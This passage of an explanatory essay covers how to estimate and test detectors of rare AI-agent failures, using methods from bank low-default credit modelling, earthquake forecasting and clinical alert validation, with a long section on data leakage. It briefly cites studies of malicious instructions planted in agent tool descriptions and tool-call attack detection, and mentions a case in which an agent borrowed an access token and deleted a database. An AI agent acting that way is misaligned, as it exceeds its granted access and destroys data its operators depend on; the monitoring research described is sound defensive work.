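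With many features, a linear rule can almost always separate a few incidents from the other runs. Baidya and colleagues turn each step into 1,024 numbers. If an analyst replaced those numbers with noise and picked 12 of the fleet's 50,000 runs at random, a linear rule could still separate the 12 perfectly, but it would be useless on the next run. If the rule scored runs by their projection onto the average of the 12, the 12 would score around nine standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of the other runs would reach about four.

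In 1993, David Firth proposed a correction that keeps the coefficients finite by adding a small penalty to the fit. In the simplest cases, this means adding half a failure and half a success to each group. If none of the 12 incidents came from the 10,000 runs that used the payments tool, the estimated risk for those runs would be 0.5/10,001, or 0.005%, instead of zero.

In 2001, Gary King and Langche Zeng, political scientists studying wars and other rare events, published a related correction for logistic regression's tendency to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples. They also showed how to reduce data collection by keeping every event and only a sample of the non-events, then adjusting the model's constant term. If the analyst trains on the 12 incidents and 120 successes, the odds of failure are 1 to 10 in the sample, against about 1 to 4,166 in the fleet. The adjustment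 therefore divides the predicted odds of failure for each run by 417, so a run that the unadjusted model scores at 50% has an adjusted risk of 0.24%.

These corrections fix a small problem. When only the base rate is being estimated, having just 12 incidents biases the log-odds by about −0.04, which makes the estimated odds 4% too low. The 95% interval for the same rate runs from roughly half the estimate to 1.75 times the estimate, and no correction can make up for having so few incidents.

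### When nothing has failed

The 10,000 runs with the payments tool are an example of a common situation, in which an operator has many runs and no failures and wants to know how safe that is. The calculation is the one that Ruan and colleagues used to bound recall. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that equal to 1 − γ gives the upper bound at confidence level γ:

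*p* = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/*n*)

At 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. (A two-sided 95% interval has only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, so its upper bound is 3.7/*n*.) At 50% confidence the bound is 0.7/*n*, and at 99.9% it is 6.9/*n*.

If the payments tool completes 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. The whole fleet's rate is 0.024% (12 incidents in 50,000 runs), so this record does not show that the tool is safer than average. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence needs about 300,000 runs without a failure.

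### Borrowers who never default

Banks have to estimate default risk from such records. Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, requires a bank that uses its own credit ratings to estimate a *probability of default* for each rating grade. These probabilities help determine how much capital the bank holds against its loans. Some portfolios, such as loans to governments or other banks, can go years without a default, but an estimate of zero would treat them as riskless.

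Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the upper confidence bound as the estimate of default probability. Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A (the best), 400 in B and 300 in C, none of whom defaults in a year.

The only thing they assume about the grades is that the ranking is right, so that A is no riskier than B and B no riskier than C. The worst case for A that the ranking allows is that all three grades are equally risky. In that case, all 800 borrowers count as evidence about A. By the same argument, the 700 borrowers in B and C count for B. Grade C has only its own 300, because nothing in the ranking limits how much riskier it is than the others. Pluto and Tasche call this *most prudent estimation*. It gives these upper bounds:

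| Grade | Borrowers counted | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.09% | 0.17% | 0.29% | 0.37% | 0.57% | 0.86% |
| B | 700 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.66% | 0.98% |
| C | 300 | 0.23% | 0.46% | 0.76% | 0.99% | 1.52% | 2.28% |

The pessimistic assumption lowers the bound for grade A because it adds 700 borrowers, none of whom defaulted. With only A's own 100 borrowers, the bound at the 75% confidence level would be 1.38% instead of 0.17%.

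An operator could rank agents in the same way, with read-only agents as grade A and agents that can delete databases as grade C. Failure-free runs by the more dangerous agents would then count as evidence for the safer ones, but not the reverse.

Because the grades are pooled, defaults in B and C also raise the bound for A. If two borrowers in B and one in C default, the bound for A at 75% confidence rises from 0.17% to 0.65%, although nobody in A defaulted and the default rate of the whole portfolio is 0.375%. Pluto and Tasche concede that some practitioners may find this too conservative. They suggest shrinking all three estimates until their average matches the upper bound for the whole portfolio, which brings A down to 0.54%.

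With so few defaults, one or two can also contradict the ranking. If B had two defaults and C had none, C's bound would be lower than B's, even though C is ranked as riskier. Pluto and Tasche don't say when a bank should conclude from this that its ranking is wrong.

They also warn against using the method for a single grade in a portfolio that otherwise has plenty of defaults, because an upper bound for one grade isn't comparable with averages for the rest. Agent developers can easily make the same mistake. A new agent with 1,000 clean runs has an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, while an old one with 12 incidents in 50,000 runs has an average of 0.024%. The new agent looks 12 times as risky only because it has a shorter record.

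### Defaults with a common cause

Borrowers do not default independently, since a recession hurts many of them at once. Pluto and Tasche represent this with the model behind the Basel II rules. Each borrower's fortunes in a year are

√ρ × *S* + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

*S* is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and ξ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A borrower defaults if the total falls below a threshold chosen to make the long-run default probability *p*. The *asset correlation* ρ sets how much the economy matters. Pluto and Tasche use 12%, the lowest value in the Basel II formula for companies. With no defaults in the year, the bounds become:

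| Grade | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15% | 0.40% | 0.86% | 1.31% | 2.65% | 5.29% |
| B | 0.17% | 0.45% | 0.96% | 1.45% | 2.92% | 5.77% |
| C | 0.37% | 0.92% | 1.89% | 2.78% | 5.30% | 9.84% |

For grade A, the bound is 3.5 times as high as before at the 95% level and six times as high at 99.9%, because a year with no defaults may just have been a good year for the economy. Suppose the true long-run default rate is 1.31%. The chance that none of the 800 borrowers defaults is 0.08% in a year with an average economy, 8.5% if the economy is one standard deviation better than average, and 47% if it is two standard deviations better. Averaged over all possible years, the chance is 5%, which is why 1.31% is the 95% bound.

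Adding borrowers from the same year helps less than it would if defaults were independent. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, calculated bounds for portfolios with a single default. Going from 125 borrowers to 2,000 divides the 90% bound by 16 if defaults are independent, but by only seven if the asset correlation is 18%.

More years of data help a great deal. When Pluto and Tasche followed the same 800 borrowers for five years without a default, the 95% bound for grade A dropped from 1.31% to 0.16%, an eightfold fall with five times as much data. Five good years in a row are much less likely than one, provided the years are not too similar. Pluto and Tasche assumed a correlation of 0.3 between the economy's state in one year and the next, and admitted that such choices are partly "a matter of taste".

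A thousand clean agent runs in one week under one model version may likewise be the equivalent of a single good year.

### Which confidence level?

The main objection to the method is that its estimates depend heavily on the confidence level, which someone has to pick. In the table for independent defaults, grade A's estimate is four times as high at 95% confidence as at 50%.

Pluto and Tasche list the choice of confidence level first among their open questions. They argue for moderate levels because the usual alternative, the average of past default rates, also has a substantial chance of being too low. But they reject the popular argument that low levels are enough because the capital formula already adds a safety margin for bad years. That margin allows for a bad economy but not for uncertainty about the long-run default rate, which the confidence level is meant to cover. They expect the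 choice to involve expert judgment and think supervisors may have to set a common level.

Tasche later tried to avoid using a confidence level. His Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, a distribution for the bank's beliefs about the default rate before it sees any data, and updates it with the observed defaults. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and *k* of *n* borrowers default independently, the average of the updated distribution is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For one default among 1,000 borrowers, this gives 0.20%, which is between the upper bounds at 50% confidence (0.17%) and 75% confidence (0.27%). For grade A's 800 borrowers without a default, it would give 0.12%.

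He also proved that, when defaults are independent, a prior that leans slightly towards high default rates gives Bayesian upper bounds identical to Pluto and Tasche's. The average under that prior is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), almost the same as before.

Correlation matters much more than the choice between these priors. For one default among 1,000 borrowers, the estimates are:

| Asset correlation | 50% bound | 75% bound | 90% bound | Bayesian estimate, any rate equally likely |
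|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% | 0.27% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| 18% | 0.38% | 0.94% | 1.94% | 1.70% |
| 24% | 0.51% | 1.34% | 2.91% | 2.72% |

Tasche took the correlation values of 18% and 24% from the Basel II range and acknowledges that there is no convincing reason to prefer them to other values. The bank can't estimate the correlation from a single year of data, so it has replaced one arbitrary number with another that is harder to notice.

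The choice of prior can also change the estimate substantially. Tasche recommends a version that rules out default rates above 10%, and at 18% correlation this lowers the estimate only from 1.70% to 1.61%. If the bank rules out rates above 1%, however, the estimate drops to 0.47%. An operator whose agents have always failed in well under 1% of runs might think such a limit reasonable, but it would largely determine the estimate. The Bayesian method is still an improvement for a bank that has no view on the confidence level, because it produces one number that rises with correlation, though choosing the prior still requires judgment.

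### What regulators require

Banks adopted the confidence-bound method despite these objections. Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, calls it widely used. Tasche suggests that its adoption may be partly due to a rule from Britain's former Financial Services Authority that required banks to estimate default probabilities from the upper end of a confidence interval.

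The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which now supervises British banks, keeps that approach in its statement SS11/13. The approach applies when a bank has seen 20 or fewer defaults under a rating system and cannot get reliable estimates from outside data. Only defaults from periods relevant to the model count towards the 20. The bank must use the upper bound of a confidence interval and account for the number of defaults and years, and for dependence between borrowers and between years. It must then adjust the result if other information suggests that it is wrong. Pluto and Tasche left the choice of confidence level to supervisors, but the PRA lets each bank set its own.

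A fleet with 12 incidents would fall under the PRA's limit of 20. If the incidents are treated as independent, the upper bound on its incident rate would be 0.030% at the 75% level and 0.039% at the 95% level, compared with the observed 0.024%. These bounds are proportionally much closer than they are with no failures, when the 95% bound is more than twice the 75% bound. The choice of level therefore matters less with a dozen incidents, even though they provide little information about the detector.

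The PRA's *SS4/24* (2024), a statement on banks' internal models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has separate chapters on calibration and on margins of conservatism. According to the PRA's *Credit risk* (2024), the regulator had also proposed restricting banks' use of their own models for low-default portfolios, namely loans to governments, banks and large companies. The Bank of England's disclosure instructions require banks to publish how they estimate and check default probabilities for these portfolios. Agent developers have no equivalent duty to explain how they estimated a failure rate from a handful of cases.

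### Six busy weeks in Central Asia

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) re-examines its author's own earlier results, giving a rare view of how conclusions from a few events hold up. Alim had trained a small neural network to forecast the weekly number of earthquakes in each of 17 large square cells covering the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains. The test period lasted 144 weeks, which gives 2,448 cell-weeks. Only six of these were busy, with three or more earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5, and two of the six fell in the same week.

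Six busy cell-weeks were enough to expose one large error. ETAS, a standard model in which earthquakes trigger aftershocks, forecasts the average number of earthquakes in each cell-week. Its forecasts imply only 0.72 busy cell-weeks when combined with the usual Poisson formula, which treats the earthquakes within a week as independent. If that were right, the chance of a mismatch this large would be about one in 11,000. Adding one *dispersion parameter*, which lets counts vary more than the Poisson formula does, raises the expected number to 4.45, which fits the data well.

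The six events could not show which of the better models was best. A linear model with a dispersion parameter predicted 4.84 busy cell-weeks, and a version of ETAS that simulates aftershocks within the week predicted 5.47. The neural network predicted anything from 1.99 to 8.55, depending on the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The results table in the earlier version used one seed, and five of its six effects changed sign when Alim tried five seeds.

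The earlier version also reported that the network beat a linear model. It still did in the new analysis, by 6.6% on *deviance*, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident wrong forecasts. But only the network could learn that some cells are more active than others. When Alim gave the linear model a separate constant for each cell, the network's lead fell to 3.4%, and the network was ahead in only two of five years.

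Even that lead came from one of the 4,420 cell-weeks scored. One cell had no earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more from 2010 to 2019, so the linear model's constant for it fell towards minus infinity, and the model forecast one earthquake per billion weeks there. Two then occurred there in one week of April 2020. The linear model's deviance for that cell-week was 81.7, compared with an average of 0.395 for the other cell-weeks that year. Without that cell-week, the network is 0.7% worse than the linear model.

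The runaway constant is a case of separation, the same problem that gave the payments tool an estimated risk of zero. Alim notes that a constant pulled towards the other cells' values would have avoided it, but did not fit one. Firth's correction would have added about half an earthquake to this cell's record, putting the forecast near 0.001 a week and cutting that deviance to roughly 26.

### The blind test

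In September 2026 Alim froze the code, wrote down predictions and tested the models, without retraining them, on earthquakes from January 2024 onwards. The new period had 2,397 cell-weeks, seven of them busy.

| Forecast | Busy cell-weeks implied, first test (6 occurred) | p-value | Busy cell-weeks implied, blind test (7 occurred) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETAS, Poisson | 0.72 | 0.00009 | 0.39 | 0.0000003 |
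| ETAS, dispersion parameter | 4.45 | 0.58 | 4.16 | 0.25 |
| ETAS, aftershocks within the week | 5.47 | 0.93 | 5.16 | 0.52 |
| Linear model, dispersion parameter | 4.84 | 0.71 | 15.2 | 0.003 |
| Neural network, dispersion parameter | 1.99 to 8.55 | 0.031 to 0.85 | 5.84 | 0.74 |

The finding about Poisson forecasts held up. Three of Alim's predictions failed:

| | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
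| Total forecast by ETAS, as a share of the earthquakes that occurred | 70% to 130% | 64% |
| Neural network's deviance, compared with the linear model with a constant for each cell | Within 3% | 48% lower |
| Total forecast by the aftershock simulation | 10% to 40% too high | 20% too low |

One earthquake sequence explains most of this. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake in January 2024 led to 45 recorded events in a single cell-week, twice the highest count in the training data. The linear models received inputs far outside the range they had been fitted on and forecast far too many earthquakes, up to 685 in one cell-week with cell constants and 9,957 without. The network's forecasts stayed at or below 2.1, which missed the aftershocks but raised its deviance much less. From May 2024 onwards, when the region was quieter, the deviances of all these models were within about 6% of one another.

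Alim has not published the written predictions, so readers have to take Alim's word for them. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake was also public knowledge by September 2026, so Alim may have known something about the new period even though the models were not fitted to it. Neither point makes the failed predictions less credible, since an author has little reason to invent predictions that failed. The network's 48% advantage deserves the same caution as its earlier 3.4% advantage, because a single earthquake sequence produced most of it and the next large earthquake could favour a different model.

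## Leakage of the answer into training and testing

Alim froze the earthquake models before scoring the new period, so they could not have learned anything from it. Most tests of failure detectors reuse existing data, so information about the answers can easily reach the detector. *Leakage* means using information in training or testing that would not be available when making a real prediction. It usually makes a detector look better than it will be in use. Confidence intervals don't reveal leakage, because they cover only random error.

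*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gathers evidence of leakage from 17 scientific fields. The reviews it cites found problems in all 62 radiology papers examined, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 11 of 58 in software engineering. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars, another rare event. Complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, but their advantage disappeared once the leakage was removed. The problem has persisted. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes software that checks medical models for leakage, cites a 2025 finding that leaky methods were common enough in psychiatric brain imaging to affect the conclusions of meta-analyses.

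### Overlapping windows

Suppose a detector reads windows of ten steps, moved forward one step at a time, and an analyst randomly assigns 80% of the windows to training and the rest to testing. Most test windows share nine steps with each of their two neighbours, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of those neighbours is in the training data. Prefixes of a run overlap even more, and neighbouring prefixes usually have the same label. A detector can therefore do well on the test by memorising runs.

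Windows of length *T* that move forward *s* items at a time share *T* − *s* items with their neighbours. *ST-GAT* (Parkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a study of network attacks, avoids this by using windows that don't overlap. But one attack can still fill several windows, and a random split can put some of them in training and others in testing. This affects rare events most. One type of attack appears in only three of the study's test windows, so recognising one of them from a near-copy in training would raise recall for that type by 33 percentage points.

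*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured the effect of having records from the same recording in both the training and test sets. With one set of features, a detector caught 80% of attacks when whole recordings stayed together and 94% when records were split at random. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 88% both times, so an analyst who compared only F1 scores could have concluded that the split made no difference. Random splitting can also add false alarms, which offset the gain in recall. With another set of features, it lowered precision from 87% to 73%.

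### The same task or incident on both sides

Putting all of a run in either training or testing doesn't prevent leakage if the training data contain other runs of the same task. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured this leakage with a detector originally called MCPShield, which uses the record of an agent's calls to outside tools to detect tampering with those calls. It classifies finished sessions, so its scores don't measure early warning, but early-warning detectors face the same problem when their data are split.

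The data contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones from 80 tasks. Zavrak trained the same type of model twice, once with a random split and once with all sessions of a task on the same side of the split. The *metadata* features were the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from its inputs. The *content* features represented the text of the inputs and responses.

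| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, split by task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 points |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 points |

Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can identify a task from the tool names and memorise how its sessions were labelled, which does not help on a new task. The size of the metadata gap is uncertain because AUROC with the task split varied by about 0.1 across only three repetitions. The lower figures apply to new tasks, but a company whose agents repeat the same 80 tasks every day might benefit from some of this memorisation.

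Leakage between tasks can also produce a false finding. *GRADE* (2026) examines whether knowing which earlier steps each step relied on improves prediction beyond simple counts such as the length of the run. On 600 coding runs, this information raised AUROC by 0.085 with a random split. When no task appeared in both the training and test sets, AUROC changed by −0.011, which was indistinguishable from zero. The 600 runs covered 35 tasks, and only five of these had any successful runs, so a model could find every success by recognising those five tasks. On 660 customer-service runs, splitting by task reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028.

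Published splits can also draw training and test runs from the same source tasks. *Dream2Discern* (2026) reports this overlap for 26 of the 332 test runs in the collection by Zhang and colleagues. These runs make up 8% of the test set, so the overlap could raise accuracy by at most eight percentage points.

Leakage also occurs when runs from the same incident appear in both the training and test sets. If one expired password makes nine runs fail and an analyst splits runs 80/20 at random, there is an 87% chance that both sets will contain some of the nine. A detector that learns the login error from seven of them will probably catch the other two, but this is no evidence that it would catch the next incident.

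Splitting by task may not prevent leakage, because one outage can stop agents on many tasks and so appear in both the training and test sets. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in forecasting in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. If a model is trained on Germany's DAX share index through the COVID-19 crash and tested on America's S&P 500 over the same weeks, it has in effect already been trained on the crash, although the two series share no data. They explain this mechanism but don't measure how much it inflates scores.

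### Features that depend on the future

A feature leaks if its value at step 10 depends on anything that happens later. For example, a company's database may store the number of retries in each run and update it as the run proceeds. An analyst who exports the table afterwards gets the final count and may attach it to every prefix of the run. Dividing each risk score by the run's highest score causes the same problem, because nobody knows the highest score until the run ends.

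Korkmaz shows how strong this effect can be even when the split is correct. He simulated 40 people with three measurements each and gave the model features that were mostly noise. Its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.92 when he added each person's average outcome over all three measurements, which includes the outcome being predicted. Each person's measurements were always on the same side of the split, so all of the increase came from the new feature. An equivalent feature for agents would be a customer's failure rate calculated from a table that already includes the current run.

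Researchers often test detectors after a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first 25%, which can leak the run's final length in a way that is easy to overlook. If successful runs take 20 steps and failed ones continue until a limit of 100, the first 25% is five steps of a successful run and 25 steps of a failed one, so a detector could separate them perfectly by counting steps. Testing every run after five steps would remove this difference.

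Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this with their reconstruction of Automata, a published failure detector. Its AUROC was 0.630 when it read the first 25% of each run, but 0.566 when it read about as much and stopped after a fixed number of turns. Final run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so the detector probably did better with the 25% cutoff mostly because that cutoff revealed how long the run would be.

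Labels may still depend on later information, such as a run's final length, because they record what happened. Huang and colleagues label each prefix by whether the run fails within a chosen horizon, which requires knowing where the run ended, but they never give the final length to the detector. The detector's features have to be computable at the moment of the alarm.

Fixed checkpoints have a different weakness because short runs end before the later ones. In one collection studied by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, 79,929 runs reached the second turn but only 35,554 reached the twentieth. A detector can seem to improve with time only because the remaining runs are easier to tell apart. To check this, they followed the same 63,657 runs from the first turn to the tenth. AUROC between attempts at the same task still rose from 0.509 to 0.598, so later turns contained more evidence.

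### Alarms after the decisive error

A failed run often begins well, goes wrong at some step and then continues for a while. Prefixes that extend past the error are usually the easiest to recognise as failing. If a test counts alarms on these prefixes as early warnings, it rates the detector as predicting failures that have already begun.

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each failed run and mark the first critical error that the agent never corrected. They labelled prefixes before that step as on track and later ones as failing. They compared detectors trained on these labels with detectors trained on final outcomes, where every prefix of a failed run is labelled as failing. At a risk threshold of 0.5, the detectors trained on final outcomes would have stopped 87.3% to 93.0% of the successful runs, compared with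 27.6% to 28.6% for those trained on the marked errors.

Some of that improvement may not come from better detection. Relabelling the healthy beginnings as on track leaves fewer positive examples, so the fitted model's scores are generally lower and exceed 0.5 less often. Comparing the two sets of detectors at equal recall would show how much the new labels improve detection.

In their main test of early stopping, Pan and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the detector stops the run at or after the marked error and before the run's natural end. When allowed to stop up to 20% of the successful runs, the best detectors caught about 44% of the failures on each of two benchmarks. Such a stop saves the remaining steps but may not prevent damage. In the PocketOS case, an alarm after the agent borrowed the access token would have been in time to save the database only if it came before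 the deletion. A test of early warning therefore needs to mark the harmful action as well as the first error.

The first error is also hard to locate. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted agents from intermediate points of failed coding runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. The chance of success should drop at a step that caused the failure, but it did not drop at 66% of the steps that four advanced language models marked as the error. Models of different lineages chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases.

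Pan and colleagues compared their model's labels with human ones on 150 runs, and 80% of the marked steps were within one step of the human choice. People and the model therefore tend to pick nearly the same step, but both may be picking a visible symptom instead of the cause. An evaluator can test how much this matters by moving the boundary a few steps earlier and recalculating the results.

### Antibiotic orders and sepsis

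The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used clinicians' antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of the doctor's suspicion. The order is in the patient's record when the model makes its prediction, so this is not information from the future. But an alarm is supposed to tell staff something they have not yet noticed, and a test that includes scores made after the order doesn't measure whether it does.

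In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. The researchers measured 0.63 when they counted each hospitalization once and used only scores from before the onset of sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a precision of 12%.

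When the Michigan researchers also included scores from the first three hours after sepsis onset, the AUROC rose to 0.80, inside Epic's range. Late scores could therefore explain much of the gap, although this doesn't prove that Epic's tests included them. The definitions of sepsis also differed, since Epic used billing codes and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria.

A later Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, went further and left out predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The remaining predictions were about as accurate as guessing. By then Epic had revised the model to depend less on antibiotic orders.

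In agent logs, the equivalent of an antibiotic order is any sign that a person was concerned, such as an engineer opening the run, pausing it or revoking a token. Evaluators can follow the Michigan example and score only the prefixes that end before the first such action.

### Clues left by the way a dataset was made

Detectors can also learn the label from quirks of the dataset, like the hijacking detectors that learned benchmark wording. In Zavrak's main dataset, every attacked session used one language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions used eight. A detector that reads the text could score well by recognising GLM-4-Flash's style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model, but couldn't rule out that the text did. Splitting by task doesn't remove this clue, because it appears in both the training and test sets.

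Pooling datasets can leak the answer when a session's source helps predict its label. When Zavrak combined several sources, one of them contributed 832 normal sessions from a different agent framework and no attacks. AUROC rose from 0.917 on the main dataset to 0.971 on the combined one. Zavrak warns that the detector may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. The combined test also lacked a split by task.

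Timestamps can also leak the answer. In the study of internet-connected devices, the timestamp feature set gave a macro-F1 of 99% even when no recording was split between training and testing, probably because the attacks were staged at particular times. Those times would not help detect a real attacker.

Sometimes the leak is in the labels. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their earlier experiment, in which some agents received tool descriptions with malicious instructions and others received clean ones. The labels their grading program assigned depended on which description each agent had received. When an agent correctly completed an authorised task with two tools, the program labelled the run benign if the description was clean and a successful attack if it was malicious.

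When they graded the agents' actions without that information, 58 supposed attacks or attempted attacks turned out to be authorised work. Only four real cases remained, three leaks of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding. A detector trained on the old labels could have scored well just by recognising malicious descriptions, even where the agent ignored them. Ahmed and Abbas propose keeping the record of the agent's behaviour fixed, changing only the record of the experimental condition, and checking whether the label changes. If it does, the label can't be used to measure behaviour.

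### How to split the data

The right split depends on what the detector has to cope with in use:

- **By time.** Train on the earlier period and test on the later one. This measures how the detector would have done next month, including on tasks that recur. Training labels also have to be limited to what was known at the time. If an agent pays the wrong account on day 65 and the customer complains on day 80, a detector trained on day 70 would have had that run labelled as a success.
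- **By task.** Keep all runs of a task on one side, together with any edited copies of them. This measures performance on new tasks.
- **By incident.** Keep all failures with a common cause on one side. This measures performance on new causes, but someone has to investigate the causes first.

These rules can be combined, but the groups grow quickly. If an expired password stops tasks A and B, and a broken tool stops tasks B and C, then keeping each task and each incident whole puts every run of A, B and C on the same side of the train-test split.

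When data are split by time, some training examples near the boundary still overlap test examples. Each example spans the period from the first step its features use to the last step its label depends on. *Purging* deletes every training example whose span overlaps that of a test example. An *embargo* also deletes training examples from a set period after the test ends, because the effects of the test period may persist. It is needed only if some training data come after the test, as in cross-validation, where each part of the data serves as the test in turn. Marcos López de Prado popularised both rules for financial data in 2018.

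For example, a detector might read ten-step windows from one long-running agent to predict failure within the next five steps. The test windows end at steps 701 to 800. The first begins at step 692, and the label of the last depends on events up to step 805. A training window ending at step 690 overlaps the test because its label depends on steps 691 to 695. Purging removes the training windows that end at steps 687 to 700 and 801 to 814, which is 14 on each side. An embargo of 50 steps would also remove those that end at steps 815 to 864.

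Everything else the analyst fits to data also has to come from the training side, including the averages used to rescale features, the values that fill gaps, the choice of features and the alarm threshold. Pan and colleagues rescaled their features using only the training part of each split. But for each limit on wrongly stopped runs, they reported the best detection rate among all thresholds that met the limit on the same runs they were scoring. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the runs, and may then exceed the limit or catch fewer failures. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of early stopping by tuning thresholds on 250 tasks and reporting results on 250 others.

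### Dividing a dozen incidents

The invented fleet has enough successful runs (49,980) to follow these rules easily, but it has only 12 incidents. If eight incidents go to training and four to testing, a detector that catches all four has a 95% interval for recall from 40% to 100%. If the data are split by time, the number of test incidents also depends on chance. The last 30 of the fleet's 100 days would contain 3.6 incidents on average, but if incidents fall at random there is a 25% chance of two or fewer. Purging an incident that straddles the boundary reduces the number of usable incidents by one.

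Grouping can also make a test impossible. One of the collections in *GRADE* has 188 failed runs, but they come from only two of its 11 code repositories. When each repository was kept whole, three of every five test sets contained no failures, so their AUROC was undefined.

Researchers can test a detector on each of 12 incidents in turn, training it on the other 11 each time. This uses every incident as a test, but the detector often learns from later incidents to predict earlier ones. Training only on earlier incidents avoids this but yields fewer results. If testing starts with the seventh incident, there are six results, and catching all six gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100% for the detection rate.

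It may be better not to train on the incidents. Dubey's detector learns only from successful runs, and the fleet has enough of those to set the threshold as well. All 12 incidents would then be available for testing, provided nobody used them to design the detector. A developer who reads the 12 incident reports and then adds a feature for borrowed access tokens has fitted the detector to those incidents by hand. Only incidents that occur after the feature is added can give a clean test, and at the fleet's incident rate, collecting another 12 would take about 100 days.

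## What chance and simple rules achieve: the earthquake case

Even without leakage, a detector that adds nothing can pass a test if the test compares it with something too easy to beat. The usual comparison is with chance, which requires a *null hypothesis* describing how alarms and failures would coincide if the alarms carried no information. The *p-value* is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a result at least as good as the observed one. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but the hypothesis can be false for reasons unrelated to the detector. Seismologists have argued about this problem for decades.

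### A rule that needs no seismology

Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, tested a rule that anyone could follow. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. On a global catalogue for 2000–2004, it raised 2,013 alarms, one for each such earthquake.

Large earthquakes have many smaller aftershocks, which are easy to predict. Luen and Stark therefore counted an earthquake as predicted only if no larger one had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days. The rule still had 85 successes, about 4% of the earthquakes. Without that restriction it would have had 320.

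They then ran a common significance test. They kept the alarms and each earthquake's location and magnitude fixed, and shuffled the dates among the earthquakes. After each shuffle, they counted how many earthquakes fell inside an alarm by luck. In 1,000 shuffled catalogues the count never exceeded 48, so the p-value was below 0.001, which by the usual standard means that the rule predicts earthquakes.

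It passes because earthquakes come in bursts, and a moderate one sometimes precedes a larger one nearby. Shuffling scatters each burst over five years. The test therefore rejects the idea that earthquakes occur at random times, which is false whether or not anyone can predict them.

The test also holds the alarms fixed, even though each alarm follows an earthquake and different earthquakes would have produced different alarms. Rerunning the rule on every shuffled catalogue would correct this, but the rule would still pass, because shuffling removes the bursts of earthquakes that help it score well on the real catalogue.

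Whether 85 successes are impressive depends on how much of the real earthquake pattern the null hypothesis keeps. Measured as area multiplied by time, the alarms cover at most 0.036% of the Earth's surface over the five years. If earthquakes were spread evenly over the globe, fewer than one of the 2,013 would fall inside an alarm by chance. Shuffled catalogues, which keep the real locations, produced up to 48 successes. A null hypothesis that also kept the bursts should produce about 85, because the rule has no other source of success.

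Serious prediction methods have relied on similar tests. In 1999, Vladimir Kossobokov and colleagues reported predicting four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, with a p-value below 1%. Their null hypothesis allowed earthquake rates to differ between regions but not over time. Luen and Stark object that the test ignored clustering in time and held the predictions fixed.

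### Comparing with a rule instead of with chance

Luen and Stark propose leaving the earthquake record as it is and comparing the predictions with those of a simple rule. A weather forecaster who can't beat "if it rains today, it will rain tomorrow" adds little. For earthquakes, the simple rule is to raise an *automatic alarm* after every earthquake above a certain size. The analyst adjusts the rule until its alarms cover the same share of time and space as the predictions being tested, then compares how many earthquakes each predicted. If the rule raises too many alarms, the analyst can toss a biased coin after each earthquake and raise an alarm only on heads.

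Luen's doctoral thesis, *Earthquake prediction*, found that ETAS, the standard aftershock model, predicted Southern Californian earthquakes only slightly better than automatic alarms, which are triggered by an earthquake and depend on its size. The alarms have one parameter, compared with five for ETAS. The advantage of ETAS would be small even if earthquakes really followed the model.

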